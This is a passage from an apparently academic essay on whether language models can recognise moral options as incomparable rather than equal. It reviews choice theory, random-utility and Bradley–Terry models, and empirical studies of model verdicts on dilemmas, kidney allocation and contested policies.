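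His objection to weighted sums follows from the proof about scores. For every pair of options, an agent that adds up results using fixed weights either ranks one option above the other or ties them, so it cannot find any pair incomparable.

A Pareto front seems more promising because it doesn't require weights. It contains every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, so it includes both staying and going. Wang objects that it contains too much. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front, since each is better in some respect, though nobody would find that choice hard. The front also doesn't distinguish incomparability from equality. A bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and one of 1 apple and 7 oranges are both on the front whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable.

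The front leaves out information that the weights in the earlier example provide. Two options are both on the front when each scores higher on one of the two values, so a weight of 0 favours one option and a weight of 1 favours the other. Using the front alone therefore means allowing every weight from 0 to 1. For example, an option that scores 10 and 2 and another that scores 1 and 2.1 are both on the front, but the first leads by at least 3.5 points for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A researcher who supplies that narrower range can distinguish this easy choice from the student's hard one.

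So Wang's objection rules out using the front alone. Several sets of weights would do better, as he recognises in proposing an ensemble of reward models. He points out that engineers who use robust optimisation, a method for deciding under uncertainty, also work with a range of weights but assume that one set is correct, whereas his ensemble assumes that no single set is. An agent could use the same weights under either assumption, so the mathematics still doesn't determine what the range means.

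### Can choice behaviour ever be enough?

Wang makes the stronger claim that choice behaviour alone can never clearly identify incomparability, because he thinks incomparability is a matter of conceptual and normative reflection. If he chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona, he may have preferred Lisbon all along, deliberated until he came to prefer it, or found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily. Similarly, Goodman argues that if Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, we cannot infer that she thinks the pie is at least as good.

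These examples show that a single choice is poor evidence. A pattern of choices can show more, especially if the chooser may keep both options. Suppose someone keeps both A and B, and also keeps both B and an improved A, but takes only the improved A when choosing between the two versions of A. If the person keeps two options only when neither is better, exact equality between A and B can't explain this pattern. Economists have built formal theories on such patterns. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes how Eliaz and Ok weakened a standard consistency condition on choice in 2006 so that incomplete preferences could account for what people choose.

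Benavoli and colleagues show that the inference can work in a simulation. Their simulated chooser has two hidden utility functions and returns every option that is best on at least one of them. If two options have utilities (7.25, 1.79) and (9.47, 3.05), it returns only the second, which is higher on both functions. If the utilities are (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), it returns both options, because each is higher on one function. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a statistical model recovered the two utility functions, up to changes of scale that preserve their order. The task was fairly easy, since the researchers had fixed the number of utility functions at two and the chooser never departed from its rule. Still, the result shows that choices can sometimes separate incomparability from equality, given an assumption about how the chooser chooses. Wang himself relies on small improvements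 to draw that distinction.

His claim holds up better against uncertainty, because the two recovered utility functions might both be permissible or might be rival hypotheses about which one is correct. Forced choices are even less informative. One model might be unsure of the right weight and, each time it has to choose, act on a weight drawn from its distribution of confidence. Another might regard many weights as permissible and draw one of those each time. If the two distributions match, the models will have the same win rates for every pair of options, even after any option is improved.

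Benavoli and colleagues work out what an observer would see when a chooser draws weights in this way. The chances of picking A are approximately

Φ(average lead ÷ (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ turns its argument into a probability using the normal curve, τ is the spread of the weights, and d₁ and d₂ are A's leads on the two values. The chooser looks like someone with one utility function and some noise, but there is more noise where the values conflict. Let the average weight be 0.5 and τ be 0.05, so that about 95% of the weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Against B, the improved A leads by 5.2 on one value and trails by 5 on the other. Its average lead is 0.1, the noise is 0.05 × 10.2 = 0.51, and it wins about 58% of the time. Against the original A, its average lead is also 0.1, but the noise is only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and it wins practically every time.

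A utility model with the same noise for every pair must predict the same win rate in both contests. Even forced choices can therefore reveal a conflict between values. However, the same pattern would appear if the weights represented doubt. To distinguish doubt from incomparability, a researcher must assume something about how the chooser handles doubt. For instance, an unsure chooser that follows expected value should pick the improved A over B every time and give up some value to learn the right weight.

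Wang could reply that such an assumption is not itself behavioural evidence, but inferring an ordinary preference from behaviour also takes assumptions. Goodman cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that inferring a reasonable reward function from a person's behaviour requires normative assumptions. If needing an assumption made behavioural evidence worthless, nobody could learn from a person's choices that they prefer tea to coffee. Wang's claim is more plausible as a warning that we cannot use choices to distinguish doubt from incomparability until we know something about how the chooser decides.

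### False precision

A researcher who ignores this may treat a model's split answers as noise around a true score and average them. The resulting number or ranking implies a more precise comparison than the underlying judgment supports.

Some of the rankings will be spurious, like the 5.1 to 5.0 verdict for staying. More data makes the problem worse by making these rankings look better supported. Suppose a model draws its weights as above and picks the improved A over B in 58% of trials. After 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 48% to 67%, so the researcher can't yet say which option wins more often. After 10,000 trials, it runs from about 57% to 59%. The extra trials have only measured the average more precisely, but the narrow interval looks like overwhelming evidence that staying is better. Different weights still favor different options as much as they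 did at the start, with leads from −0.92 to +1.12.

Averaging also produces false ties. If staying and going both average 5.0, a researcher may record them as equally good and infer that any improvement to staying makes it better than going. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak gave a related warning in 1959 that if an analyst interprets every inconsistent choice as indifference, indifference will probably become "all-pervasive". *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* quotes this warning and replies that an analyst can avoid the problem by limiting, on theoretical grounds, which choices count as indifference.

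Both mistakes are easy to make with model ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models rated the same responses ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the most common one, and ties between responses were pervasive. The researchers sought a method that would give stable ratings and separate the responses more finely. That is sensible if one response is better and the ratings are too crude to show it. But if two options are incomparable, the same method would turn a tie into a ranking without any better grounds for it.

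The problem can begin with the human judgments that researchers use as a standard. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three sources of variation in people's ratings: real differences in how they interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, and 50 answer yes. It may be that 50 are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't, or that all 100 think both answers are reasonable and half happened to pick yes. The total is the same in both cases, but in the second, all 100 would have marked both answers if the form had let them.

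Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. Toxicity is a narrower question than what Sartre's student should do, so the figure may not carry over to moral verdicts. The test does show that discarding the difference can change which system people trust.

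Benavoli and colleagues think the same fault affects how developers align AI systems. Developers usually collect preference data by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say the answers are incomparable. A reward model trained on this data will treat arbitrary picks as evidence about what people value. Experiments on models often impose the same restriction. For example, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* requires a model to choose one item from every possible pair.

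### The case for using a score anyway

The best defence of scores is that hard cases still require a decision. Sartre's student could not both stay and go, and an autonomous vehicle must choose a path at every time step. Its software typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice back to the driver would defeat the purpose of the vehicle and could be dangerous.

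A score can also make a trade-off explicit. If a hospital states that it gives equal weight to two values, its critics can argue that one deserves more and work out which decisions would change. They would have much less to dispute if the hospital gave only its verdict. Fixed weights also treat similar cases alike, whereas someone who draws new weights for each case may give opposite answers to two people in the same position. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls expected utility theory an ideal candidate for specifying rewards, although the paper develops an alternative to single-number rewards.

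Giving up single scores has theoretical drawbacks too. The usual replacement, a set of utility functions as in Aumann's model, implies the independence axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* considers a principle that seems hard to deny: if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

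The defence gives a good reason to act on a score, but not to believe that the option with the higher score is better. A hospital can adopt w = 0.5 because it needs some rule, while admitting that 0.45 would have been just as reasonable. Wang's example of liver transplants shows how to separate the action from the belief. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US data, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Each policy produces a definite ranking whenever a liver arrives, so the decision doesn't stall. The researchers plotted the trade-offs between total deaths, fairness between regions and transport distance, rather than combining them into one score for each policy, and left the choice of policy to the people responsible for it.

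In many cases the loss is harmless. If the same option comes out ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, it also comes out ahead on average, so reporting one number doesn't change the verdict. The loss matters only when the range of scores straddles zero, and a reader can't identify those cases from the single score.

The defence is weakest for a language model that simply rates staying and going at 50 out of 100. The vehicle's engineers can inspect and change their weights, but the model gives two scores without any weights. The scores could have come from a weighted sum, a guess or a tendency to answer in the middle of the scale, so they don't make any trade-off explicit.

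## Do models ever answer that neither option is better?

A model can only report that neither option is better if the researcher accepts that as an answer. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, an early large survey of models' moral choices, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did not accept it. They gave 28 models scenarios with two possible actions each and mapped their responses onto those two actions. One action was clearly preferable in 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, while neither was clearly preferable in 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were split in the high-ambiguity ones.

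The survey's method for finding out where a split comes from is still useful. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to the models in six versions, using three templates and listing the actions in both orders, and sampled repeated answers to each version. If the versions count equally, their definitions imply that

entropy of all the choices pooled = average entropy within a version + disagreement between versions,

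where the disagreement is a standard measure (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) of how far the choices in each version differ from the pooled ones. Take a model that always picks whichever action comes first. It is certain within every version but reverses its choice when the order changes, so its pooled entropy of 1 bit is 0 + 1. A model that splits evenly in every version also has a pooled entropy of 1 bit, but as 1 + 0. Among the models that seemed unsure about the commonsense action in easy cases, some were swayed by the wording and others stayed split however the researchers asked.

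*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), a plain-language account of the survey, interprets consistency across wordings as a sign that the model understands the question the same way each time, and certainty within a wording as a sign of how firm its opinion is. On this reading, a model that stays split under every wording would understand the question but have no firm opinion. The method rules out wording as the explanation but doesn't show whether the model is unsure or treats the actions as incomparable or equal.

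Some models had clear preferences even in the high-ambiguity scenarios. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Google model agreed especially strongly with one another. They may all have treated the same actions as better, or similar training may have led them to choose in similar ways.

### Verdicts on everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, let models choose from more answers. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

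To measure how settled the verdicts were, the researchers asked each model about a random 200 of the dilemmas 15 times and calculated

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers giving verdict k. Dividing by log 5 makes this normalised entropy 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five categories. One dissenting verdict in 15 gives about 0.15, and an even split between two verdicts gives about 0.43. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 0.055, so they nearly always repeated themselves. Qwen averaged 0.093 and DeepSeek 0.157.

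They then had another model rewrite the dilemmas, for example by changing an irrelevant detail, retelling the story in the third person, or adding a sentence in which the narrator claims to have done nothing wrong. To test whether entropy predicted changed verdicts, they computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted how often the verdict on a rewritten version differed from the verdict in run 1. They left run 1 out of the entropy calculation because an unusual verdict there would have raised both numbers. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, for the link between self-consistency and changed verdicts.) In a fitted statistical model, raising the entropy from 0.05 to 0.4 roughly doubled the chance of a change, from 15–25% to 35–55%.

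Repeated verdicts are useful but limited evidence that a judgment is fragile. They don't show why, because divided confidence and a range of acceptable weightings can both split a model's answers.

The verdict that no one was at fault was the least stable, changing in 54.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the model had blamed the other party. In one dilemma, a man questions whether his girlfriend should drink Earl Grey, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him instead.

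A considered judgment of incomparability should usually survive a small change, so we would not expect it to behave like this. But the added sentence might be evidence about the man's attitude, and rare verdicts may be easier to change. Blaming the other party made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, and most changes were towards that verdict. "No one at fault" also doesn't quite mean that neither party behaved better, since two people can both be blameless even if one was kinder.

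The prompt format had a larger effect than rewriting the dilemmas. When the researchers gave the models only the dilemma, with no instruction to pick a verdict, 21.0% of responses to the original texts contained no verdict, compared with 0.2% when they asked for an explanation followed by a verdict and 2.0% when they moved the instructions to the system prompt (the message that sets up a conversation). The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% under the standard format to 9.2%.

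A response without a verdict might reflect missing facts, moral doubt, incomparability, or a tendency to give advice rather than judge. The classification is also unreliable on the distinction that matters most here, between "no one at fault" and "more information needed". A language model sorted the free-text responses into the five categories, and two people who checked 100 of them agreed with each other on only 66.1%. This distinction was one of those they often disagreed about. If people have trouble telling a neutral judgment from a request for facts, an entropy calculated from the labels can't recover the difference.

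### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models an explicit option not to choose. They adapted scenarios and human answers from *Indecision Modeling*, the study that let people say they were indecisive. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and the chooser knows each patient's age (18, 32, 55 or 90), daily drinks before diagnosis (0, 1 or 2) and number of dependents (0, 1 or 2). Nine of the 14 scenarios vary one attribute, and the other five involve a trade-off, for example between a younger patient and one who drinks less.

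At first, the models had to choose a patient. Each model answered the 14 scenarios 60 times, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation because the people in the original study had also answered in sequence. Among people, 17.31% of choices went to the patient the majority had not chosen. Among the eight models in this comparison, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama-3.3-70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

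The gap is large, but it is between disagreement among many people and variation in one model's answers. A minority of 17% could consist entirely of people who never hesitated. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital might consult one model repeatedly, and its answers would then not reflect the disagreement among people. That is a good reason to care about the gap, but it doesn't show that the models were more certain than any individual person.

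The coin-flip experiment addresses hesitation more directly. The researchers repeated the 14 scenarios with "flip a coin" as a third answer. People chose it at a fairly even rate across the scenarios, while the models chose it in what the paper calls "very few cases". Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people did.

Even when people chose to flip a coin, their reason isn't obvious. A person might flip it because the patients seem exactly equal, because she can't tell which should get the kidney, or because she finds their claims incomparable. She might also think fairness requires giving both patients a chance, even if one would benefit slightly more. People flipped at a fairly even rate across the scenarios, which fits this last explanation, or a general reluctance to decide who lives, better than incomparability. If conflicts between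 values were the main reason for flipping, people should have flipped much more often in the five scenarios with trade-offs than in the nine that varied a single attribute.

Concern for fairness could also produce a false positive in a small-improvement test. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide which of two patients to treat, and would still flip it if one of them were expected to live a month longer. She may find the patients incomparable, or she may think an extra month is too small a reason to deny the other patient a chance. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking which outcome would be better and, separately, how someone should choose between the patients.

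The researchers also tried four other wordings in place of the coin. These helpfully narrow down what the answer could mean, though none of them expresses incomparability:

| Answer offered | What a model choosing it might mean |
|---|---|
| "Flip a coin" | The patients are equal or incomparable, the model is unsure, or a lottery is fair |
| "Both patients deserve the kidney" | Each has a strong claim, which leaves open whether one claim is stronger |
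| "Neither patient deserves the kidney" | Each has a weak claim, which also leaves the comparison open |
| "Both patients are too similar" | They are equal, or the difference is too small to matter |
| "I need more information" | The model lacks facts that could settle the choice |

The models rarely chose any of these answers, though the wording somewhat affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. "Too similar" is an especially poor description of a hard trade-off, because a young heavy drinker and an old abstainer differ in both age and drinking habits. A model that treated them as incomparable would have had no accurate answer to give.

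Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on a narrow set of examples from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on 30 of each person's decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other 10. With the coin available, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 65.83% of the human decisions, up from 45.23% before the training. None of the models had flipped the coin before the training, but all of them did afterwards in a substantial share of cases.

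The models mostly flipped the coin in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. They seem to have learned that people sometimes flip a coin, but not when. Some of this mismatch was probably unavoidable, since each prompt described the two patients but not the person whose answer the model had to predict. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well as Qwen, scoring 64.40%, which suggests that there was little more to learn from the descriptions.

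### Contested policies

A kidney scenario leaves out much that a doctor would want to know, so it might lead people to hesitate for reasons that don't affect models. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) instead uses public questions on which reasonable people disagree and countries have adopted different policies. For instance, New Zealand and Germany have legalised and regulated sex work, while Sweden criminalises buying it. Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs its own.

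The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other. Nikolaev found that both large and small models "surprisingly rarely" declared neutrality. The models were often incoherent, but when they took a stance, they agreed with one another remarkably closely.

This scale lets a respondent declare indifference between two policies, but not support for both. A model might therefore choose the midpoint because it regards the policies as equally good, doesn't know which is better, finds them incomparable, or has learned not to take sides on political questions. Midpoint answers were rare, which suggests that none of these reasons often determined the models' answers. But a model that finds two policies incomparable might avoid the midpoint because it doesn't regard them as equally good.

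### Studies in which models are often neutral

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found much more neutrality. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and to judge 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. The models could pick either option, answer that both were equal, or answer that it depends or that they could not decide.

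When the models compared values in the abstract, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. The models differed more on the dilemmas. Llama models mostly picked an action, versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly every case, and Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

The separate "equal" answer improves on a coin flip, but "it depends / cannot decide" still covers several states. For abstract values, "it depends" may not express doubt. A model could be certain that privacy matters more than truthfulness in a medical file and less in a court, and "it depends" would then be the correct answer to a question that mentions neither setting. In a detailed dilemma, the same answer could mean that facts are missing, that the model is unsure about morality, or that the actions are incomparable. The "equal" answer is also ambiguous, because the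 prompt explained it as "both actions are equally valid/invalid", which someone might say of two permissible actions without thinking them exactly equal in value. The prompt also listed the answers in a fixed order, so a weak model's bias toward the third letter could be mistaken for a judgment that the actions are equal.

The neutral answers seem to contain information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its answers about values in the abstract and once from its forced choices in the dilemmas, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the abstract questions also forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally and the researchers dropped those answers. If the neutral answers had been random, dropping them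 should not have raised the correlation. The model probably gave them when it had little or no tendency to favour one value, which could be for any of the reasons above.

When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained to rank the values. Dropping the neutral answers makes sense for someone who needs a ranking, but it discards the evidence about whether a ranking exists. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test of models' political stances, offers "neutral" and "not sure" as separate answers, but it too leaves both out of part of its analysis. Comparing the cases in which a model chose each answer would be one of the easiest ways to check whether it distinguishes doubt from a neutral judgment.

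These models are often neutral, while the models in the kidney study almost never were. The selection of models probably explains some of the difference, since the results varied so much from one model to the next. It is also easier to answer "it depends" than "flip a coin", which recommends leaving someone's life to chance. A model could treat the patients as incomparable and still reject the coin on the grounds that a doctor should take responsibility for the choice.

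Neutrality can also be a habit that has little to do with the options. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how models respond to arguments on controversial issues, found that Claude Opus 4 declined to take a stance on legalising abortion 37.8% of the time, on sanctuary cities 68.9% and on gun control 83.3%. Supplying arguments drastically lowered the refusal rate, even when the arguments were balanced. Balanced arguments give little reason to favour either side, so it is hard to explain the change as the model resolving its uncertainty. More likely, the arguments changed what kind of request the model thought it was answering.

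Another way to relax a forced choice is to add better options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and models could choose either original action, a compromise, or an alternative that reframed the problem. In dilemmas that called for advice, when people chose one of the added options, GPT-5 also chose an added option about 80% of the time. When people chose an original action, GPT-5 did so only half the time. Compromises account for most of the agreement. Choosing a compromise shows that a model rates it above both original actions, or at least as acceptable, but not how the model compares those two actions. Sartre's student might have accepted a way to fight from his mother's village and still been unable to rank staying with her against leaving to fight.

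In his paper on hard choices, Wang wrote that no study had shown that language models can identify options as incomparable. The later experiments have not clearly changed this. Models in those experiments chose neutral answers, sometimes very often, but none of the answers was specific enough to count as identifying incomparability.

### What a decisive answer shows

When models are forced to choose, the rarity of neutral answers doesn't show that they believe one option is nearly always better. The company Crow Tech asked 42 models to choose between pairs of ordinary words when neither was supposed to be correct. In more than 48,000 answers, it found regular preferences for particular words and positions, and concluded that these were not evidence of belief. Moral verdicts are vulnerable to the same effects. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang,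 2026) attributes a bias in models' yes-or-no verdicts to the form of the question and not to changes in moral judgment.

The sampling method can make a model look more decisive than it is. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities p and 1 − p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it picks the first with probability

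p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

With p = 0.7, it picks the first answer 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 89% at 0.4, and always as the temperature approaches 0. Scherrer and colleagues and Dickerson and colleagues used a temperature of 1, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 0.4, and Mahajan and colleagues used 0. Their rates of split verdicts are therefore not directly comparable, and a verdict that never changes at temperature 0 might have been a close call. (The formula applies only roughly when a model writes an explanation first, because the randomness then also affects the explanation.)

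Even at temperature 1, a model can choose consistently without being confident that its choice is better. It might be unsure and follow an average estimate that slightly favours one patient, or it might treat the patients as incomparable and choose by a fixed rule.

Some models in the kidney study behaved as if they followed a rule that puts one attribute first. In a second experiment, with eight types of patient who differed in age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B always preferred the lighter drinker. People usually favoured younger patients too, but might choose an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. A rule of this kind leaves hardly any pair undecided. If the models really value the attributes in this way, their decisive answers reflect their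 values, and the fault is that they give no weight to considerations that people find important. The rule could equally be a shortcut for producing an answer. This is plausible because Lee et al. (2026), in *CLASH*, a set of high-stakes dilemmas, list early commitment and overcommitment among the ways that models' reasoning about values goes wrong.

A decisive answer is better evidence of a belief when the model could have answered neutrally, so the kidney results are some evidence of one. Models gave neutral answers to the open pairs in the logic problems, where the case plainly called for them. In the kidney scenarios, they had five different neutral answers available at one time or another and still named a patient. The simplest explanation is that they were disposed to treat one patient as the better choice. But the logic problems had a correct neutral answer, and models may have learned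 from ordinary multiple-choice tests that an answer such as "I need more information" is usually wrong unless something is visibly missing.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the four open models went from never flipping the coin to flipping it often after fewer than 4,000 examples, but they didn't learn which cases people found hard. Training could presumably also lower the rate of neutral answers, and a developer who rewards clear and helpful answers might do this unintentionally. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model treats neither option as better. It is more informative to look at which cases the model answers neutrally, especially if the same cases stand out when a researcher reorders the options, improves one of them slightly or asks for the model's reasons.

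## Is the variation in a model's choices noise around one ranking?

When a model chooses differently between the same two options on different trials, researchers usually assume that it has one ranking and applies it imperfectly. They express this with a random-utility model. Each option has a fixed score, every choice adds a new random error to each score, and the option with the higher total wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version with normally distributed errors in 1927. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, has a simpler formula:

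P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))),

where θ_A and θ_B are the scores. Equal scores give a win rate of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A researcher who fits this model to a win rate near 50% will conclude that the two options are almost equally good, because the model has no setting for incomparability.

For any single prompt, the variation in a language model's choices is noise around one ranking. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling a token is mathematically the same as adding a random error, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the highest total. But these scores belong to answers such as "A" and "B" in one prompt, and an option might effectively have different scores against different alternatives. A single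 ranking explains a model's choices only if each option keeps roughly the same score across comparisons.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and made the models choose between pairs of them. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model,

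P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

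Mazeika and colleagues' evidence of completeness is weaker. They measured it by how confidently a model chose one outcome over another, and found that larger models were more decisive and more consistent when the order of the options changed. But in a forced choice, a model that treats two outcomes as incomparable and always picks between them by the same rule will look perfectly decisive. They acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent.

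When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret these indecisive choices as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. They average the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the models' other choices much better. This is good evidence that the models choose by position when they prefer neither outcome. It isn't evidence of indifference in particular, since a model that was unsure or found the outcomes incomparable could also choose by position.

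### The win rates that each reading predicts

An indifferent model should respond differently from the others when one option improves. Suppose a model initially chooses A and B equally often, and a researcher then improves A by d units. If the model valued A and B exactly equally and chooses without error, it should choose the improved A every time, however small d is.

Now suppose that A's original lead over B could be anything from −10 to +10, with every value equally likely. After the improvement the lead runs from −10 + d to 10 + d, and the share of that range above zero is

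(10 + d) ÷ 20.

Improving A by 1, 5 and 10 units therefore gives it win rates of 55%, 75% and 100%. These rates are the same whether the model draws a permissible ordering or a hypothesis about the true lead each time it chooses.

Other ways of choosing produce different curves. In the second row of the table, A and B are equal, but each score has its own normally distributed error, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 8 units.

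| State and way of choosing | A + 1 against B | A + 5 against B | A + 10 against B | A + 1 against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly equal, separate noise in each score | 55% | 73% | 89% | 55% |
| Unsure, follows expected value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsure, acts on a hypothesis drawn at random | 55% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Incomparable, follows a permissible ordering drawn at random | 55% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
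| Incomparable, tosses a coin while permissible orderings disagree | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A gradual rise in how often the model chooses A over B could therefore come from noise, doubt or incomparability. Only the comparison between the two versions of A, in the last column, distinguishes noise from the other two, because every hypothesis and every permissible ordering ranks the improved A higher.

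No column separates doubt from incomparability without an assumption about how the model chooses. This is the strongest part of Wang's objection to behavioural evidence. Even the flat stretch in the last row is ambiguous, because an unsure model that tossed a coin until it was certain which option was better would produce the same 50%, 50% and 100%. Researchers also can't distinguish an unsure model that follows expected value from one that regards the options as exactly equal, unless they add another test, such as offering to reveal the ranking for a price.

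For each point on these curves where the win rate is near 50%, a researcher needs about 400 independent trials to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The trials also have to preserve the model's randomness. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise choose the improved A 55% of the time chooses it every time, so doubt and incomparability would both look like exact equality.

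### A test for a single ranking

The table also shows why some splits can't be ordinary noise. The Bradley–Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's model, in which every option has the same amount of independent noise, both imply strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This follows because X's lead over Z is the sum of its lead over Y and Y's lead over Z. In the rows where the model draws a hypothesis or an ordering, the improved A beats the original every time, and the original A wins half its contests with B. The rule then requires the improved A to beat B every time, but it does so only 55% of the time. Philosophers use a small improvement that fails to settle the choice as evidence against exact equality, and such a failure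 therefore also violates this rule.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies the rule to seven open-weight models. Each of its four tasks has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. For each pair, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

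For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the win rate fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. To estimate how much shortfall chance alone would produce, they ranked the items by average win rate, fitted the curve that best predicted each pair's result from the gap between the two averages, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from that curve. The real choices nearly always fell further short than the simulated ones. This excess remained within each of eight fixed combinations of instructions and presentation order, so changes in either couldn't explain it.

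This rules out a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for A and 0.5 for the others. Then B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats B 54% of the time and C 58%. The rule requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, so a single ranking can break it if one item is much noisier than the rest.

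But unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. The study reports such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of average utilities can reproduce those choices, whatever the noise.

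### Several orderings in one model

Several rankings can together produce a cycle even if none of them contains one. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of voters rank the candidates A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Multiple latent orderings* proposes that a language model's choices work like the results of such a vote, because the model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values.

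To test this, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own set of scores. Their formula is

P(A beats B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ ÷ 2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(A beats B)],

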